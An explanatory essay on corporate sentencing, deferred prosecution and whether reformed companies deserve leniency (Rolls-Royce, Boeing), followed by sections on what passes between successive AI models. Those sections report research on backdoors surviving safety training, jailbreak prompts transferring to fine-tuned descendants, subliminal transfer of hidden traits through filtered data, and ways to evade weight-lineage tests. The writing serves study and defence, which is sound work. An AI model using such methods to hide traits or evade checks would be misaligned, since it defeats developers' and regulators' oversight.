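Federal judges sentence companies under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a chapter of the national sentencing guidelines. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge can depart from them.

The court first sets a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that ranks offences by seriousness, the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The court then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5.

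| Factor | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Senior staff took part in the offence, condoned it or ignored it, or managers widely tolerated it | +1 to +5, rising with the size of the company |
| An earlier conviction for similar misconduct, or two civil or administrative rulings | +1 within ten years, +2 within five |
| Breach of a court order or of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
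| An effective compliance programme at the time of the offence | −3 |
| The company promptly reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | −5 |
| It cooperated and accepted responsibility | −2 |
| It only accepted responsibility | −1 |

The score determines the two multipliers applied to the base fine to get the bottom and top of the fine range. For a score *s* from 1 to 10, they are 0.2*s* and 0.4*s*, so a score of 5 gives a range of one to two times the base fine. Scores above 10 get the same multipliers as 10, and scores of zero or less get 0.05 and 0.2.

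The formula doesn't cover environmental offences like burying arsenic, so suppose instead that the packaging company commits a fraud. In 2024, when it has 1,200 employees, it sells food containers with faked safety certificates. Its finance director knows and does nothing. The table sets a base fine of $10 million for this offence, which is at level 28, and that is more than either the gain or the loss. The finance director's involvement adds 4 points, so the score before any credit is 9.

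| What the company did | Score | Range for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 9 | $18–36 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility once investigators arrived | 7 | $14–28 million |
| Reported the fraud before anyone else was likely to find it, then cooperated and accepted responsibility | 4 | $8–16 million |
| Did the same, and already had an effective compliance programme in 2024 | 1 | $2–4 million |

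It is hard for a company to qualify for the last row, because a senior officer's involvement normally rules out credit for the programme. The company keeps the credit only if its compliance staff report directly to the board, the programme caught the fraud before outsiders did or were likely to, the company told the authorities promptly, and nobody running the programme was involved. Amendments that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) published in April also raise fines. The base fine at level 28 rises to $15 million for offences from 1 November 2026, which would increase every figure in the example by half.

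Suppose that in 2025 the company fires the finance director, replaces the board and writes excellent new rules. Its score doesn't change, because a compliance programme earns the 3 points only if it existed at the time of the offence. This makes sense if the score measures how much the company was to blame in 2024. A company that took real care but was let down by a few employees was less to blame than one that took no care, and reforms in 2025 don't change how much care it took in 2024.

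New owners don't give a company a clean record. When a court counts earlier offences, it looks at the "underlying economic entity", whatever its legal structure or ownership. Changes of staff don't matter much here either. If a company reorganises as a new legal entity, it keeps its old record. If two companies merge but remain separately managed divisions, each division keeps its own record. A buyer that takes the physical assets but not the ongoing business doesn't inherit the record.

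Later reform affects the court's decision about supervision. The court has to put a company with at least 50 employees on probation if the company still has no effective compliance programme on the day of sentencing, or if probation is needed to make it change in ways that reduce the risk of further crime. For a serious offence, probation lasts between one and five years. The court can make the company design a programme, report on its progress and allow unannounced inspections of its books. A company that has already reformed has a good chance of avoiding most of this. It can also ask the judge for a lower fine under general sentencing law, but the fine formula doesn't entitle it to one.

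### The decision to charge

Most of the benefit of reform comes before a case reaches court. The policy described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* (2026) covers all federal corporate crime except some antitrust offences. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

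A company that falls just short can still get a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to pursue the case if the company meets certain conditions. These agreements cover companies whose report was honest but didn't qualify, and most companies with an aggravating factor. The penalty is 50–75% below the bottom of the guideline range. In the example, a company that reported its own fraud would pay $2–4 million instead of at least $8 million.

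Fixing the problem means finding and addressing its root cause, disciplining the staff involved and running a compliance programme that suits the company's risks. So although the reforms of 2025 don't affect the culpability score, they can determine whether a court ever calculates one. Foley's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that about a week after announcing the policy, the department used it to decline to prosecute a company over foreign bribery.

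The policy is stricter about old offences. An earlier criminal settlement counts against a company if it was reached within the last five years, or however old it is if the misconduct was similar. A similar offence from 1995 could therefore still count, even if the company's staff have changed since.

Prosecutors also consider factors unrelated to reform. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* describes a later memo under which they are to give great weight to whether a fraud involved government programmes or threatened national security. In December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice added guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI (*Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*, 2026).

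### Rolls-Royce and Boeing

A deferred prosecution agreement is a middle option between dropping a case and taking it to trial. Prosecutors file a charge but suspend it, usually for a few years, while the company pays, cooperates and reforms. If the company keeps to the agreement, they drop the charge.

The British engine maker Rolls-Royce entered into a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2017. The charges included conspiracy to corrupt, false accounting and failure to prevent bribery, and the conduct spanned three decades, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO completes £497.25m Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Rolls-Royce PLC* (2017). In England, a judge must find that such an agreement is in the interests of justice. The judge, Sir Brian Leveson, wrote that at first he found it hard to see when any company would be prosecuted if Rolls-Royce was not.

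Leveson approved the agreement anyway, partly because Rolls-Royce had a new board and executive team, who had ended the old practices. In his view, it was no longer the company it had once been. He also gave weight to its cooperation and to the harm a conviction might do to innocent people.

Rolls-Royce still had to pay, so Leveson can't have meant that the offender had ceased to exist. The Serious Fraud Office's *Rolls-Royce PLC* lists £258 million in surrendered profits, a penalty of £239 million and about £13 million in costs. The penalty included a 50% discount, which Fieldfisher's *Rolls-Royce cooperation not confession unlocks 50% DPA discount* (2017) attributes to the company's "extraordinary cooperation" with investigators. So the new leadership helped Rolls-Royce avoid a trial, but it was the cooperation that halved the penalty. Prosecutors dropped the case when the deferred prosecution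 agreement expired.

Boeing's agreement depended more on reforms it had yet to make. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator over flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and the victims' families, and to strengthen its compliance programme. It would report on its own progress, without an independent monitor.

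In January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout the company. Boeing replied that it had kept its promises.

No trial settled the dispute. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how a monitor would be chosen. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead offered a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the crash victims' families and $455 million for its compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, though he disagreed with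 the decision, as Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*.

Boeing had also replaced its chief executive twice since the crashes, but the first replacement had sat on the board since 2009, before the company launched the 737 MAX. "New management" can include people who held other roles at the company during the wrongdoing, so a court needs to ask what they knew and did then.

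Leveson had an easier job than the American prosecutors because he could examine changes that Rolls-Royce had already made. Completed reforms are easier to check than promised ones, though two cases aren't enough to show that they work better.

### Whether companies reoffend less

The evidence on how well deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements work is poor. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of their effectiveness.

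In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10–20% of recent major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That is the share of settlements involving repeat offenders, which can differ from the share of companies that reoffend. Suppose 100 companies settle, 10 of them offend again, and those 10 are among 50 companies that settle in later years. Repeat offenders then make up 20% of the later settlements, although only 10% of the original companies reoffended. Very large companies also have more opportunities to break the law, and more regulators watching them.

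Prosecutors offer agreements to the companies they think will reform, so comparing those companies with ones taken to trial wouldn't show whether the agreements reduce offending. A company with better compliance may also appear to offend more because it finds and reports more of its own misconduct.

Sentencing figures have similar limits. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that in fiscal year 2025 courts applied the fine formula to 36 organisations, 35 of which had no compliance programme. This may be because programmes prevent crime, because companies with programmes persuade prosecutors not to charge them, or because most convicted organisations are too small to have one. Choosing between these explanations would require data on how many similar companies without convictions have programmes.

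Watnik (2023) cites an older Sentencing Commission review in which 10.4% of convicted organisations had a compliance programme, but only 11 organisations, or 0.5% of the total, got a lower score for it. That is about one in twenty of those with a programme. The others may have had weak programmes, or lost the credit because a senior manager was involved in the offence or because they reported it too late.

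The best broad evidence is probably a 2016 review by the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, who combined the results of 58 studies of measures against corporate crime. Most measures had no clear effect on their own, but combinations did better. This gives some support to deferred prosecution, which combines a penalty with reform and some supervision, but only indirectly, because much of the research concerns regulation and inspections.

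### Reform as the punishment itself

In *Clockwork Corporations*, Diamantis (2018) proposes making reform the punishment instead of a reason to reduce it. The paper argues that retribution and deterrence, the usual aims of punishment, call for penalties so severe that they would destroy many companies. Prosecutors don't want to close large employers, so they offer agreements that punish too little.

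Diamantis would abolish corporate fines. Under his "character theory", a court should instead find the defects in a company's structure that led to the crime and make the company remove them. Judges could weigh the need to punish against the better parts of the company's character. Fells Wargo, a bank he invented, has a quota of eight accounts per customer. It would have to drop the quota and satisfy the court that its new sales rules worked. This would be much like probation under the present guidelines, but without a fine.

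Hasnas (2018), in a response also called *Clockwork Corporations*, praises Diamantis's article but thinks no account of corporate punishment can succeed. He regards the proposal as a form of regulation. Caulfield and Laufer (2018) object instead that the theory uses the language of character and virtue but is really about producing good results. In his reply, *Looking Glass*, Diamantis (2019) quotes their description of it as "an orthodoxly consequentialist proposal" and accepts much of what they say.

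Hasnas has a point, since a regulator could order the same changes without a conviction. A conviction adds a public finding that the company committed a crime, but it isn't obvious why anybody needs that finding if the changes are all that matters.

Deterrence is a bigger problem. Suppose a crime brings in $10 million, and a company that is caught has to return the money and spend $3 million on reform. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the crime pays on average as long as 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p*, which is true whenever *p* is below about 77%. Few corporate crimes carry a risk that high. A defender could say that courts should order more expensive reforms, but then the expense would deter crime in the same way a fine does. Under the theory, a court also has nothing to order if the company has already reformed, as the dye company had by 1975.

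### Reform for show, scapegoats and unpaid victims

A company can write rules and train staff without changing how it makes money, which the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec called "cosmetic compliance". The guidelines partly deal with this by requiring a programme to be "generally effective". But one failure doesn't prove a programme ineffective under that rule, so a court has to judge whether a crime was an exception or a likely result of the company's incentives. Independent monitors can help with that. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that the Justice Department will no longer require them for companies that report themselves and cooperate fully. This makes reporting more attractive but leaves the department more dependent on what companies tell it about their own reforms.

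Credit for replacing managers also gives a company a reason to blame people who have left. Those people no longer control its records or lawyers, and the company may understate how far its targets and pay schemes encouraged what they did. Boeing's 2021 agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and cleared senior management. Prosecutors then tried one of the pilots, who had left Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Shareholders also lost a suit against Boeing's current and former directors and officers over later safety problems, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

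The Serious Fraud Office ended its investigation of individuals at Rolls-Royce in 2019 without charging anyone, although American prosecutors obtained guilty pleas from several people over bribery connected with the company's energy business. That result may be fair if the fault lay in the organisation, but replacing the managers would then be weaker evidence that the fault had gone.

Victims can lose out because companies and prosecutors negotiate settlements without them. Judge O'Connor ruled in 2022 that the families of people killed in the 737 MAX crashes were legally crime victims, and that the government should have consulted them before making the 2021 agreement with Boeing. The Rolls-Royce agreement included no compensation for the countries where the company had paid bribes, and the £497 million went to the British state.

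### Future risk, desert and repair

People who say a company "has changed" may mean that it is less likely to offend again, that it now deserves less blame or punishment, or that it no longer owes its victims anything.

Legal practice mostly relies on the claim that reform lowers the risk of another offence. For this reason, courts order probation for companies without compliance programmes, and prosecutors look for the root cause of an offence. The claim is plausible when a company has removed a specific cause, such as a sales quota, but the research doesn't show how much the average compliance programme affects the risk.

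There is less support for the claim that a reformed company deserves a smaller penalty. The 3 points for a compliance programme reflect how careful the company was when the crime happened. The reductions for reporting and accepting responsibility look more like credit for remorse, but they also reward companies for saving investigators time. When the Justice Department announced its 2026 policy, the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, defended it as a way to get companies to come forward so that prosecutors could pursue individuals. One can accept that argument and still think that a reformed company deserves the full penalty. Leveson came closer to treating reform as a reason for leniency in itself, though he had several other reasons.

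The rules on repair go against the third claim. Under the guidelines, a court should normally order full restitution to identifiable victims, however much the company has changed, and the Commission doesn't count this as punishment. There are exceptions, such as when there are too many victims for restitution to be practical. If the company keeps any gain after restitution, the court adds it to the fine. Boeing's experience fits the general rule. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes a family preparing to ask a jury for damages over the 2019 crash.

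When a company can't afford to pay both its victims and its fine, the court has to reduce the fine. The guidelines have no similar rule for money a company spends on its own reform. Boeing's $1.1 billion included both the money for the families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, although most of the $455 million paid for things an aircraft manufacturer should have been doing anyway.

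## What passes from one AI model to the next

When Rolls-Royce replaced its board, a judge could check who had left and which practices had stopped. A software firm that replaces a model usually can't give such a clear account, because some of the old model's knowledge and faults can pass to the new one in ways nobody intended. What carries over depends largely on how the firm makes the change.

### From a new prompt to a new model

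The smallest change is a new system prompt. Suppose the firm behind Wren, the health assistant that gave the wrong answer about two medicines, adds an instruction to warn users about that combination. Whatever produced the mistake is still in the weights, even if users no longer see the wrong answer. Câmara points out in *Inherited Weights* (2026) that much of the protection in large assistants comes from filters and other software outside the model. The same model can therefore behave differently in another service. If a competitor licensed Wren's model without the new instruction, its customers might get the old answer.

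Fine-tuning is a deeper change, but according to Câmara a fine-tuned model normally inherits the original's knowledge, its way of splitting text into pieces, its associations and opinions, hidden contents such as memorised training data, and its licence. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to start its name with "Llama". Câmara founded a company that develops its own language models, so he has an interest in stressing how little fine-tuning changes, but he mostly relies on other people's published research.

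A fine-tuned model keeps part of the old model's knowledge and loses or alters the rest, which *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares to genetic inheritance. The developer chooses the training examples but doesn't directly choose what the model loses.

Weaknesses can also pass down. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research on prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Those developed on an original model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than those developed on unrelated models. Câmara cites evidence that a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, can survive later safety training. A firm that builds on another company's model may therefore inherit a weakness it does not know about.

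If the firm instead distils the old model, training a new one on its answers, only behaviour carries over. If those answers include the mistake about the medicines, the new model will probably learn it too.

A developer can also merge two or more models by combining their weights. In the simplest version, each new weight is an average of the corresponding old ones:

new weight = *k* × (weight in model A) + (1 − *k*) × (weight in model B)

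When *k* is one half, both parent models contribute equally. The merged model descends from both, much as a company can descend from two earlier companies. But averaging gives the developer no direct way to take model A's knowledge of medicines without also taking its faults.

The most complete change is to train a new model from scratch and give it the old name. The new model may still repeat the old model's mistake if it learns from the same unreliable web page. Its training data may also include text that the old model wrote, since the web now contains a lot of AI-generated text. In that case the new model is partly distilled from the old one, whether or not the developer planned it.

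### Detecting descent from the weights

Outsiders often have to rely on a developer's account of where a model came from. Ogawa and colleagues note that model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face let developers name the model they started from, but naming it is optional and nobody verifies the answer. Developers may also have reasons to lie. Shang and colleagues consider thieves who hide a stolen model's origin, and people who falsely claim that someone else's successful model came from theirs.

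Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was derived from the other, but a thief can disguise stolen weights. Each layer of a model contains many small computing units whose order doesn't matter, so the thief can shuffle them without changing the model's answers. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a comparison that still works after this shuffling.

Most language models are a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. A block has one matrix (a grid of weights) that brings data in and another that sends the result out. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two, which gives a matrix *M* that stays the same however someone shuffles the units in between. Training tends to produce a similar pattern along the diagonal of *M* even in unrelated models, so they subtract it:

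*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) × *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*, *d* is the number of rows, and *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method then measures how closely the remainders *R* of the two models line up, block by block, and averages the results. A score near 1 indicates common ancestry, and a score near 0 indicates none.

| Model compared with the original | Average score |
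|---|---|
| The original with its weights stored less precisely | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned from the original | 0.980 |
| The original with 30–70% of its weights removed | 0.937 |
| Distilled from the original into fresh weights | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

These figures come from small models with about 30 million weights. Thakur and Khoury also tested public models against Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995, and Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same design all scored 0.0004 or less.

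The distilled models had learned to answer more like the original, yet they scored no higher than unrelated models. That is the correct result for a test of inherited weights, but it means a low score can't show that nothing passed from an old model to a new one.

The method needs the weights of both models, which must have the same number of blocks and the same width. It can't show which model was derived from the other, because the score is the same in both directions, and a merged model gets only a partial score. Someone can also evade the test by damaging the model a little. In an experiment on small networks, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, though doing so reliably reduced it by 12%.

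### Working out which model came first

Companies often keep their models' weights secret, but Ogawa and colleagues' TRACE-Edge method needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to given pieces of text. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and that later models inherit some of this increase.

For each task, such as translation, the method takes a set of questions with their answers and measures how much more probable model B finds the answers than model A does:

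*δ*(A→B) = average of [log-probability under B − log-probability under A]

It then sorts these differences across all the tasks and scores the idea that A is B's parent:

score(A→B) = largest *δ* − max(second-largest *δ*, |smallest *δ*|)

If A is the parent of B, only the task B has just learned should show a large rise in log-probability, so the score should be high. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths and then fine-tunes the result on translation, and each step raises the log-probability for its own task by 0.5. The maths model's score as parent of the translation model is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The base model's score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because the log-probabilities for both tasks have risen since the base model. Wrongly treating the translation model as the parent of the maths model gives a score of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. TRACE-Edge scores every pair and picks the family tree with the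 highest total.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 family trees of models that they had built. It found the right parent for 74% of the models on average. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models, and less often in the five trees that had nine. Accuracy fell to 56% when the method used similar examples in place of the actual training examples.

The method also assumes that the investigator knows every task the developers used for fine-tuning and has access to every model in the tree. The investigator should also know which model came first, though the researchers offer a way to estimate this. Each model must have a single parent, which rules out merging. In the tests, each fine-tuning step covered one task and used the same training settings.

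A user of Wren would almost never know all this. A regulator might be able to demand the training records, but it could probably demand the weights too. In the same test trees, a simple comparison of weights found every link between parent and child, but could not identify which model was the parent.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can pass a fault from one model to the next even when the developer deletes every answer that shows the fault before training the new model. They called this effect subliminal learning.

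van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment and repeated part of it. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt telling it that it loves owls, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers delete any reply that isn't just numbers in the right format. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists, and then ask it to name its favourite animal. Students often name the teacher's animal much more than control students do.

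The effect varied with the preference and the model. When the teacher's system prompt favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Students based on another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

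Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The owl prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which makes the teacher favour owls and also slightly changes which numbers it outputs. A student that learns to output the same numbers acquires roughly the same shift, and with it the preference for owls. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations, almost none of the preference reached the student.

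On this explanation, transfer should work best between copies of the same model, because different models represent owls differently. Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student had to share a base model or have closely matched ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions in small models, though the transfer was weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial random weights and read their training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, typically by only 0.8 points.

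Most of this research uses harmless preferences, so it provides little direct evidence about an error over medicines. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack can also pass this way, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, which the other model had scored, and still acquired a hidden trait. The researchers detected no transfer when the scoring model had a different base.

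### Whether low-rank fine-tuning causes the effect

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For example, a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one with 4,000 rows and *r* columns and the other with *r* rows and 4,000 columns. If *r*, called the rank, is 8, the add-on has 64,000 weights.

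Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, but took this as a clue to how it works rather than a reason to dismiss it.

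*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) corrected part of this. Nief and colleagues had not tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for each rank. When Feng and colleagues did so, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. However, other ways of limiting how much a model changes also strengthened transfer, as did adding more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights.

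Low-rank training (LoRA) strengthens the effect but isn't the only thing that produces it. Even if it were, the problem would still matter in practice because developers use LoRA widely. Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is fragile is better supported. In their experiments, the preference usually weakened or disappeared when the student model's system prompt differed from the one used in training.

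### An owl preference over ten generations

These experiments cover a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran three chains of ten steps each. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls, then had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. They then had that copy continue lists of numbers, and repeated the process until the tenth generation.

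At each generation, the model answered 20 prompts asking it to choose an animal, three times each. Every answer from the original teachers mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% (38 of 180 answers) in the tenth. None of unmodified Qwen's 300 answers mentioned owls.

If every step had cut the rate as sharply as the first, only about 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by the tenth generation. But the first step was unusual because its teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers alone.

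Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had shifted from unmodified Qwen's toward those of the owl-trained teachers. The tenth generation still had about 57% of the teachers' shift. If the later trend continued, each doubling of the number of generations would remove only about 7% of the remaining shift.

All the models had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." When the researchers replaced it with an empty prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted towards the teachers' on every question. To check whether the shift still had an effect, the researchers measured the difference between a tenth-generation model's activations and unmodified Qwen's under the default prompt, then added it to unmodified Qwen's activations under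 an empty prompt. Qwen then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. The same procedure with a control model that had never had the preference produced no mentions of owls.

A tester who used only the empty prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone. This raises the question of whether a developer can ever show that a known fault has been removed. The activation test doesn't solve this problem in general, because Vo and colleagues built it from the original teachers and knew what they were looking for.

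The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced a lot of usable data, so the percentages don't show what would happen in a typical chain. The filter removed about 98% of the replies from two of the eight teachers they tried. In a chain that started from such a teacher, so little data remained that the preference died out. The study also covers only one harmless trait in one model, with low-rank training, and ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually die out.

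Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that traits mostly faded or held steady when each model trained on its predecessor's outputs. The main exception was repeatedly training the same model to prefer its own answers. This could reliably strengthen a trait, but not if the researchers restarted from the original model each time. A firm that keeps adjusting one set of weights may therefore run a greater risk of strengthening unwanted traits than one that starts each release from a clean base.

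Developers may also be able to block hidden transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that found and prevented it without making the model worse at its task.

### Descent, similarity and a shared name

Wren's firm can truthfully say it has replaced the model and still leave open how much of the old one remains. Whether a model descends from another, behaves like it, and has the same name are three separate facts, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others. For example, a distilled model can closely resemble its teacher but score 0.002 for descent, while a fine-tuned model can score 0.98 and still give the opposite answer to the original model's on the question that matters to the user.

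The owl experiment is a more awkward case because every generation began as a fresh copy of Qwen. In terms of weights, the ten models in a chain are therefore more like siblings than parents and children. Comparing their weights would show that they are related, but a copy of Qwen that had never had the preference would also appear related. The preference passed down through the numbers, although no generation inherited its predecessor's altered weights. It would therefore pass the causal part of Diamantis's test for companies, which requires that a fault reached its present holder by an unbroken route.

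A company's bad habits usually last because existing staff teach them to recruits, and somebody could in principle notice and object. In Vo and colleagues' chains, the filter removed every word, and nobody reading the lists of numbers would have seen any sign of an owl. A developer could pass on a trait this way for ten generations without choosing to or even knowing it was there.

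## Which AI entity could be responsible: weights, conversation, persona or model family

When Wren's user complains in September about the answer from March, nobody can decide whether the thing that gave that answer still exists without first saying what that thing is. People who disagree about what makes the dye company last still agree on which organisation they are discussing. But "Wren" could refer to a set of weights, the computers running them, a single conversation, a character or a whole series of models. The change of model in June ended some of these but not others.

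Philosophers call this the individuation problem. Most who work on it want to know whether language models have minds and whose welfare might matter, but their conclusions also affect responsibility, since people are normally responsible only for their own acts. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the proposals in *Where is the Mind?* and accept that there may be no single correct one. Deciding whose welfare counts could therefore require a different unit from deciding who gave bad advice.

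### Weights, hardware, conversations and threads

The philosopher David Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. According to the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he thinks it is at least a "quasi-agent", with states that work somewhat like beliefs and desires. He is looking for something that, among other things, processes the user's messages, lasts through the conversation and has fairly coherent beliefs and goals.

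As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, the *weights* don't fit this description because they are an abstract pattern of numbers that need not be running anywhere and don't change during a conversation. The same weights can produce the persona of a careful pharmacist in one conversation and a pirate in the next.

The *hardware* is no better a candidate for responsibility. Data centres in New York, Texas and California might each process a different message from the same conversation, and each machine also handles many other people's conversations.

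A more promising candidate is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about the debate, compares this to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which is one real cart even though computers around the world may maintain it.

However, a product can switch models halfway through a conversation, for instance to send a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

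In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that Chalmers concentrates on the machinery and neglects experience. The objection matters more for welfare than for blame, because List's conditions for responsibility (moral judgement, knowledge and control) don't include experience.

### Whether anything lasts through a conversation

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a separate run of the model. Birch thinks the only links between one run and the next are the transcript and the similarity of the weights. He considers these far too little to make a lasting individual, and calls the appearance of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

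Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks most of the information that passes between the runs. For each token it processes, a model stores lists of numbers that encode information about the text so far, and it uses these lists when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these lists, each containing 128 numbers.

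Some of the stored information works like an intention. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". The concept "rabbit" became active inside the model before it wrote any of the new line, and this concept then steered the line towards that word.

If another model took over partway through that line, it couldn't use the old model's stored numbers. It would have to build its own by processing the transcript from the beginning, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that changes models probably contains one mind after another, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Moving the same model to another server is different, because the new server can rebuild almost exactly the same numbers.

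This is a good reply to Birch about what happens within one conversation, but it doesn't connect one conversation to another. An intention that lasts for a line of verse is also very different from a corporate policy that lasts for decades.

Suppose Wren's user reopens the March conversation in September. The new model processes the old transcript, including the wrong answer, and apologises. For Chalmers, the user is still talking to the same interlocutor. For Beckmann and Butlin, the new model is more like a new employee taking over a client's file, who can correct the earlier advice and apologise on the company's behalf but didn't give the advice herself. Their description seems better for assigning blame, since the mistake came from weights that the new model doesn't have.

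### Personas

The user might think of Wren as a character instead. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable and recognisable set of dispositions that people can interpret as a character with beliefs, values and traits. They argue that personas have a basis inside the model. In one study they cite, researchers recorded models' activations as the models played 275 roles. In one model with about 4,000 dimensions of activation, four accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

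Chalmers gets emails from people who believe that long conversations have brought out a conscious being in a language model, a character he calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen had gradually taken on the Aura character. Without changing the transcript, they shifted the numbers stored from the model's own earlier replies by about 15% towards the ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model". The character therefore seems to persist partly through the stored numbers, though this was a preliminary test on one model.

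They use such findings to develop two views about where one mind ends and another begins. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is a stretch of one conversation in which the same persona is active. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the machinery in a particular model that produces a persona, so every conversation in which that model acts as Aura belongs to the same mind.

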